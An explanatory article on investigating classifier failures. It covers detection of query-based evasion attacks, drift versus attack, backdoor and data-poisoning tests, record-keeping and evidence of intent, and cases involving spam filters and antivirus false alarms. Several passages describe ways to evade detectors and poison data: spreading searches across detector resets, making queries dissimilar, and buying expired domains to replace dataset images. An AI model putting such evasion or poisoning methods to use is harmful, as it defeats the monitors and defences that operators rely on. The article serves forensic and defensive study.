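Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on four image tasks, running each attack 500 or 1,000 times per task. Without a defence, the attacks needed about 1,000 to 96,000 queries on average to succeed. Blacklight detected every attack, usually after 2 to 8 queries. The Boundary attack took the longest to detect, at 18 to 42 queries, because it starts from a very different image and approaches the target gradually. When the system rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

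Blacklight doesn't use the sender's identity, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. Because a match links only the two images, an investigator would need other records to find out who was behind the accounts.

### Innocent queries that look alike

Blacklight falsely flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images, about 0.37% of photographs that Li and colleagues collected from Flickr by searching for the same subject, and 1.74% of frames from videos of celebrities. They submitted about 554,000 frames, so the last rate amounts to nearly 10,000 false alarms. They had also removed exact duplicates first, whereas a real log will contain some, for instance when a hospital's computer resends a film after a lost connection.

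Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on a mixture of attack queries, ordinary images and stills from fixed cameras. On average, 31% of the queries it flagged in the CIFAR-10 tests and 42% in the ImageNet tests were harmless, and most of these were camera stills.

Lee and colleagues solve this by using the order of the scores. In an attacker's search, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the score for the original class tends to drift as the attacker gets closer. The scores of camera stills should go up and down without a trend. The method therefore looks for similar images first, then applies a standard statistical test for whether successive scores are correlated. This cut the share of flagged queries that were harmless to 0% for CIFAR-10 and 6% for ImageNet, while still catching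 nearly all the attack queries. The method assumes that the stills' scores are independent, but a camera watching a street at dusk might produce scores that move steadily in one direction without an attack.

Results on images may not carry over to other inputs. Li and colleagues also got good results on film reviews, but *MalProtect* (2023) reports that in tests on malware classifiers, query attacks got past three earlier log-based detectors more than 60% of the time in most cases. Attacks got past the paper's own system about 18% of the time at worst.

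### When the log is clean

An attacker who searches on a substitute model, or on a private copy of the real one, leaves only the finished input in the operator's log. Attackers who know about a similarity check can make their queries less alike, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of systems that compare queries in pairs. Lowering the similarity threshold catches more of these attempts but raises more false alarms. Blacklight clears its stored fingerprints every day or two to save space, so a patient attacker could spread a search over many resets. In the early version of the Blacklight paper, the fastest attack of this kind would have taken about three years with daily resets.

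Suppose that 60% of evasion attackers search on the live system, that the detector catches all of them, and that 1.74% of ordinary errors match an earlier query by chance. The first two figures are invented. A match then multiplies the odds of evasion by 0.6/0.0174, or about 34, which raises a probability of 0.1% to about 3%. Without a match, the odds fall only to about 0.4 times their previous value. A thousand near-copies of the patient's film, with scores that fall gradually from 0.70 to 0.38, would be far stronger evidence than a single match.

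Even that would show only that somebody was looking for an error. The hospital's own engineers might have been checking how easily the classifier can be fooled, and a hired security tester would leave the same trail. (Whether an investigator can get the log at all is a separate problem, covered in the next section.)

### When the inputs change by themselves

The tests so far apply to one suspect input. When errors suddenly increase across the whole system, the cause may be drift, a change over time in the inputs or in what they mean. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar behaviours become more or less common, from concept drift, in which the behaviours themselves change. Concept drift can make a classifier's decisions wrong even when the data look much as they did before.

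People can easily mistake drift for an attack, for example in intrusion detection, where a classifier labels network traffic as harmless or malicious. If an office installs a new application, its traffic may be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may label it malicious. Traffic that an attacker has disguised may also be unlike the training data, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs will flag both.

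Yudin and colleagues tried to distinguish attacks from biased training data by adding noise. They trained classifiers on network traffic, leaving out one application at a time so that its traffic would be new to the model. They also planted a backdoor whose trigger made malicious traffic look harmless to the model. They replaced parts of each input with values from malicious samples and measured how much the model's raw score for "malicious" changed. If the noise damages a trigger, the trigger should stop working and the score should rise sharply.

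In one setting, with Gmail as the new application, the average change was about 225% for inputs with the trigger, 150% for Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar harmless and malicious traffic. When Tinba, a type of malicious software, was the new traffic instead, inputs with the trigger still stood out, but Tinba traffic looked no different from the rest. The best cut-off for flagging an input was about 140% to 160%, which is close to the Gmail average, so some harmless new traffic would probably exceed it.

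An older detector did much worse. It caught 96% of the inputs with triggers but had an error rate of 32%, mostly because it flagged harmless traffic. On Gmail traffic that the model had never seen, its error rate rose to 72%. These experiments used models with a backdoor, so they don't show how well the noise test would detect evasion of an untouched model. They do show that a detector that works tolerably on familiar data can fail when the data drift.

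Drift and attack can also be the same event. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), adversaries are the main source of drift in intrusion detection because they keep finding new ways around defences. In telephone fraud, drift comes both from fraudsters and from legitimate customers who change their habits. An attacker may also introduce hostile data during a genuine change, as *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out. Therefore, even if the office did install a new application last week, some of the data received since then may still be hostile.

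*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) suggests a better clue, which is that hostile drift depends on the deployed classifier. If the operators retrain the model and the troublesome inputs soon change again in a way that gets them past the new version, somebody is probably reacting to it. A new X-ray machine would keep producing the same kind of film whatever the classifier did. But reacting to a classifier isn't always hostile. The sender of the legitimate newsletter, for example, reworded it to get past a spam filter.

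The absence of a drift alarm is weak evidence that the inputs were stable. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common drift detectors can miss real changes that follow certain patterns. An investigator who relies on the lack of an alarm may wrongly blame an attacker for errors caused by drift.

Mistaking an attack for drift can make the attack worse. Operators usually respond to drift by retraining on recent inputs, and Yudin and colleagues warn that this can poison the model if those inputs include an attacker's samples. Operators should therefore keep suspect inputs out of the training set until someone has examined them.

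## How an investigation reaches a finding

Each test so far has covered one part of a system (the training data, the input or the weights) and rested on the assumption that the classifier caused the harm. An investigator has to combine the results and check that assumption. The hospital's software may have displayed another patient's result, or the classifier may have reported "finding" and the doctor overlooked it.

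### Whether the classifier caused the harm

Researchers call the investigation of AI systems after an incident "AI forensics". Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, offered what they describe as its first working definition. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, then asked whether the AI system caused the incident and why. In one of their examples, an attacker buys a delivery drone, retrains its image classifier so that the drone drops a parcel when it sees a particular person, and afterwards restores the original settings. Investigators who seize the drone will find that it works properly, although it was running a different model when it dropped the parcel.

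Schneider and Breitinger simulated the retraining with 90 image classifiers, in which one class stood for "drop the parcel". They left 30 untouched. In another 30, the attacker's images replaced the legitimate training images for that class, and in the last 30 they were added to the legitimate ones. The overall error rate was 44% in all three groups. On legitimate images of the parcel class, the error rate was 40% for the untouched models, 99% after replacement and 42% after addition, so ordinary testing exposed only the replacement.

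Schneider and Breitinger looked at which internal features each image activated. Images similar to the legitimate ones shared about a quarter of their active features with public examples of the class, while images similar to the attacker's shared about 1%. An image that triggers the action without sharing those features should therefore be examined further. But an accidental bias that the public examples lack could give the same result, and the study deliberately excluded engineering and operating errors.

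A company that trains a model on its past hiring decisions may get a dataset in which one class contains more people of a particular race or gender, without anyone wanting the model to discriminate. It therefore goes too far to suggest, as some have, that such training data alone might be enough to presume malicious intent.

### What different investigators can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun, whose 2026 proposal came up earlier, divide an investigation into four phases: collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting the result. What an investigator can do in each phase depends on her access to the system. They distinguish three levels, applied here to the hospital:

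| Access | What the investigator has | Who usually has it | What she could conclude about the missed pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data and the programs that produced the model | The developers | The 300 false labels caused the low score |
| Grey-box | Logs, settings and inputs from the deployed system | The hospital | Nobody altered the film on its way to the classifier, and similar films fail too |
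| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | A regulator or an outside team | The system misses disease more often in young women |

Investigators often have less access than this. They may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the settings.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's supplier traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspicious entry in the assistant's document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can demonstrate the harmful pattern but can't tell whether it comes from the model or its inputs, and the supplier has since updated the model.

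These grades describe confidence about the cause, which can be quite different from confidence about intent. In the hospital case, a regulator who obtained records of the rival firm's payments to the employee would know more about intent than the developers do, even if she had never seen the weights.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list drift and several kinds of attack as possible causes. They also include a null hypothesis that the model worked as built and produced a harmful output without any attack. This keeps investigators from assuming that every incident has an adversary. A report should say "we found no evidence of an attack" rather than "there was no attack", unless there is positive evidence for an ordinary cause. The null hypothesis is too broad to test all at once, but investigators can test a specific ordinary explanation, such as that the labelling program could not read one clinic's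 abbreviations.

The order of collection matters because some evidence disappears quickly. The model's internal readings for a film may last less than a second. The film as the classifier received it, after resizing, survives only if the system saved it. Logs, if someone turned them on, last longer, and weights and training data can last for years. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach.

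They also point out that the durable evidence, which is often the most useful for explaining an incident, usually stays with the developer, while the party first affected may have little more than the outputs. In the version of the hospital case that involves an attack, the patient suffers the harm and the hospital discovers it, but the developers or their contractor hold the label file and its editing history. Those companies might be liable for the error, so they have a reason not to look very hard. An investigator should ask for copies early, before anyone updates the model or tidies up the files.

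Dehghantanha and Homayoun haven't tested their workflow on a collection of real investigations, and they call it a first scaffold rather than a validated standard. The workflow's advice on what to collect is sensible, but nobody has measured how often investigators who follow it reach the right conclusion.

### Records that must already exist

Much of this evidence exists only if someone decided to keep it before the incident. In 2025 the US National Security Agency published advice on this, *AI Data Security*, with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends calculating a cryptographic hash of each dataset, which changes if even one label does. It also says the owner should digitally sign the original data, and anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision. The data's history should be in a ledger that allows new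 entries but no changes to old ones. Before each training run, developers should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails they should stop and audit the data.

These records could show which of the hospital's two histories happened, even though both end with identical label files. Suppose the developers hashed the label file as soon as the labelling program finished. In the honest history, the program itself entered the 300 false labels, so the file used for training still matches that hash. It doesn't match in the hostile history, because the employee changed the labels later.

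| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the label file | Whether the file changed after the program wrote it | Who changed it and why |
| Signatures and contributor identities | Whose key approved a change | Whether someone else was using that key |
| Label history | Which labels changed, and when | Whether the person thought they were correcting mistakes |
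| Model versions | Which model gave the film a score of 0.38 | How that model acquired its flaw |
| Inference logs | What the classifier received and what it answered | What happened before deployment |

If the employee had changed the labels before the developers calculated the first hash, every later check would have succeeded, and the records would have made the sabotaged file look trustworthy.

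Records also differ in how well they resist tampering. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes four levels of protection. The weakest is an ordinary log of who opened what. The next is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. A chain can show that an entry was changed but not by whom, and an administrator who controls the whole system might be able to rebuild it. Digital signatures add evidence of who was responsible, and a ledger spread over several organisations removes the need to trust one administrator. Vela and Pellicer's own system goes only as far as the hash chain.

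Data collected from the web needs extra care because many datasets are lists of image addresses. When a website's owner lets its domain expire, someone else can buy it and replace the images. According to the NSA guidance, an attacker can often gain enough control of a dataset this way for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. If the dataset's publisher provides a hash of every image, anyone who downloads the images can check whether they have changed. A failed check doesn't prove an attack, though, because websites often replace and resize their images.

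Ordinary practice does not yet include what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model version attestation, a timestamped proof that a particular model with particular settings produced a particular output. Without it, an outside investigator usually has to assume that the model she is testing is the one that made the error.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will require some records for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun's summary, Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned, and Article 19 covers keeping those logs. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, and Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

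An investigator can't yet count on these logs. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

The logs could help an investigator establish which film the classifier received, and so whether someone altered it. But in the hostile history, the crucial event was an edit to a label file before training, which a log of the finished system's operation wouldn't contain. Developers who want to detect this kind of sabotage will also need to keep label histories.

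### Evidence that someone meant it

To conclude that someone intended the error, an investigator needs evidence that they acted in order to produce it. Evidence of a deliberate act isn't enough, since the technician who discarded blurry X-rays did so deliberately but didn't foresee the error.

Who had access is usually the easiest thing to establish, but it proves the least. If 40 people could edit the hospital's label file, the list of suspects shrinks to 40, and most or all of them are innocent. Knowing who had access is more useful for ruling out the people who didn't.

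Timing can link a person to a change, for instance if the labels changed while only one employee was logged in. People also use timing to decide whether there was an attack at all, but the speed of a change is weak evidence of that. The NSA guidance says that slow changes in a system's performance are more likely to be drift, and abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. However, one of its own examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would happen overnight, and a patient attacker could add poisoned examples slowly.

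It is suspicious when several accounts make the same unusual change at the same time, but they may all be following the same instruction. For example, if a supervisor tells ten annotators to stop labelling faint shadows as "finding", they will all honestly change their labels in the same direction at about the same time.

Whoever benefits from abuse may not be responsible for it, as the earlier discussion of the rival firm suggested. Bursztein (2018) gives the same warning in *Attacks against machine learning*. At Google, he saw countless cases in which attackers had artificially promoted other people's legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished.

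Preparation is usually better evidence because people can make mistakes without it. The employee might have changed three labels as a trial, retrained a small model to see the effect, and then changed the other 297. A security tester might do the same, so the investigator should check whether anyone authorised the work.

The strongest evidence is often a change that no innocent process would make. If an employee used a script to find X-ray films of sick women under thirty and relabel them, the script would be very hard to explain as a clean-up. But the investigator can rule out only the innocent explanations she has thought of, so she should ask people who know the data to suggest more.

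The case for intent can become very strong when these pieces of evidence are independent and support each other. If the suspect's access, the time of the edit and the account name all come from one server log, they are not independent, because someone who forged that log could have falsified all three.

Negligence requires different evidence. Legal definitions vary, but it generally means that someone failed to take the care they should have taken. The developers in the honest history may have been negligent if they never compared the labelling program's results with a doctor's reading at each clinic. A skipped test or an unanswered complaint would be evidence of this. If they knew that the program failed at one clinic and sold the classifier anyway, they accepted a risk without wanting the error, which many legal systems treat more seriously than carelessness.

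One incident can involve both intent and negligence. The employee could be guilty of sabotage, and the developers could still be negligent for letting him edit an unsigned file that nobody checked.

In three real cases, investigators learned different amounts about the cause, the purpose and the people responsible.

### A monitor that flagged all its traffic

Vela and Pellicer built a forensic system that sorts network traffic into ordinary activity and various types of attack. When they tried it on a 16-second recording from their own computer, it labelled all 111 events as malicious. It classed 84 as attempts to guess passwords and 27 as port scans, which probe a machine for open services. A manual check found ordinary web connections. Anyone who saw only the outputs might have suspected sabotage of the model, since every error was a false alarm.

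Vela and Pellicer used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, and traced the errors to three faults:

- The system counted how many events came from one source but didn't adjust for the length of the recording, so a briefly busy computer looked like a sustained attack.
- Its list of categories had no separate entry for reconnaissance, a broader search for machines to attack, and treated it as port scanning.
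- The training program had used only the labels "normal" and "attack" and ignored the column that named the type of attack.

After they corrected all three faults, the system classed about 87% of the events as normal. This is good evidence that the faults caused most of the errors, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed. The paper doesn't explain how a model with only two classes could label traffic as two types of attack. It also says that the corrected model rightly identified a scanning computer in the recording, which seems inconsistent with its description of the traffic as legitimate.

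Routine testing had given no warning. One version of the model with the training fault had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.993 out of 1. The corrected model scored only 0.621 because it had to distinguish 18 categories instead of two. A hash check would also have missed the fault, since nobody had altered the faulty model after its creators approved it. But the third fault was visible in the file describing the model, where the field for class names was empty.

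An earlier version made an error that looked like successful evasion. It classified a real password-guessing attack as normal traffic, despite an F1 score of 0.999 in testing. The model expected 78 measurements, but the alert supplied only four, and the system filled in the rest with zeros. The attacker had not disguised the traffic. In both incidents, Vela and Pellicer could examine the whole pipeline and repeat the test after a repair, so they could support an ordinary explanation much more easily than an outsider could.

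### Spammers who reported spam as legitimate

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large malicious attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Honest users sometimes mark a message in the spam folder as legitimate, but they have little reason to do this for huge quantities of spam. The scale, the repetition and the obvious benefit to the senders support a finding of intent. The benefit is stronger evidence here than it was for the hospital's rival, because the false reports concerned the spam itself. Bursztein doesn't explain how Google identified the campaigns as malicious, so readers have to rely on his judgement, though he was in a good position to know.

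He also doesn't say whether any of the four attempts worked. Evidence that someone tried to cause an error doesn't establish that the attempt caused it. If a dangerous email had reached someone's inbox in January 2018, the campaigns would have been a plausible cause, but the filter also makes ordinary mistakes. To determine whether the campaigns were responsible, an investigator would need to train the filter with and without the false reports and run both versions on that email.

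Some precautions Bursztein recommends would make this easier. Before releasing a new classifier, developers can run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and see which decisions change. They can also require the new classifier to pass a fixed set of carefully chosen examples. If they keep the results, an investigator can see when an error first appeared and look for reports that arrived shortly before it. Limiting the number of training examples each user can supply makes an attack harder, and an attacker who gets around the limit with hundreds of accounts leaves more evidence of coordination.

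### False alarms in antivirus products

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three harmless programs as malicious, including the installer for a Brother printer. The error affected hundreds of thousands of customers before Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report what Microsoft's investigation found. A day earlier, its automated systems had received hundreds of clean files into which someone had inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malicious software. The systems learned to detect the clean parts of the files too. (They generated detection rules automatically, which is not quite the same as training a classifier, but the attack works like poisoning.)

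In the slides for their talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) also say that the first wave consisted of about 300 files that nobody had seen in normal circulation. The sender had submitted them through Tor, a network that hides users' identities. A second wave of about 2,000 junk files began at the end of April. It is hard to imagine an innocent process that puts pieces of antivirus patterns into printer software and submits the result anonymously, so Microsoft had strong grounds to conclude that someone had tampered with the files on purpose.

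It is less clear whether this person wanted the printer installer to trigger an alarm. The slides give only an assumed goal for the first wave, to find weaknesses in the automated systems. If that was the goal, the false alarms could have been a side effect of an experiment. Microsoft also searched three months of data for signs that someone had used its products to attack a chosen victim. It found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

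In 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, of tricking rivals' products into flagging harmless files for more than ten years. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they said the company wanted to gain market share and punish companies that copied its work, and that its researchers spent weeks or months at a time studying how to fool rival products. If true, this would establish motive and preparation. The campaign also allegedly peaked between 2009 and 2013, which fits the date of Microsoft's false alarms.

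But the evidence for the accusation was weak. Both sources were anonymous and declined to describe any particular attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Anyone could send a file to VirusTotal, the service that passed samples to antivirus companies, so knowing how the files were submitted did little to narrow the list of suspects. An executive at Avast, which had also received doctored files, suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense.

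The company denied the accusations. In a statement of 14 August, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said an unknown source had caused false alarms in its own products in 2012. Two weeks later, Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had never run a secret campaign to trick competitors. A guilty company would probably say the same, so the denials are weak evidence. The company could also have been a victim in 2012 and an attacker at other times.

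Kaspersky had openly run a similar experiment. It created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies were flagging them too, and Kaspersky presented the result in January 2010 as proof that rivals copied its verdicts. Boris Sharov, head of the Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had done something similar. It sent slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and told them that the files were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged the files anyway, and a week later half of the products did.

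Sharov said that both companies wanted to expose firms that followed others blindly, and he doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked a rival. He had an interest in defending such tests, since he had run one himself. Still, his account shows that an experiment can cause false alarms at rival firms without the people running it lying to anyone. Sabotage, a public demonstration or a prank could each put the same harmless file on the same list of malicious software.

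Someone probably crafted the files that misled Microsoft deliberately, but the public evidence doesn't establish who did it or why. An internal work order, the program that produced the files, or a witness willing to describe a specific attack could have changed that. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit because he wanted to fix the industry's habit of trusting shared samples, and he could do that without knowing who had exploited it.
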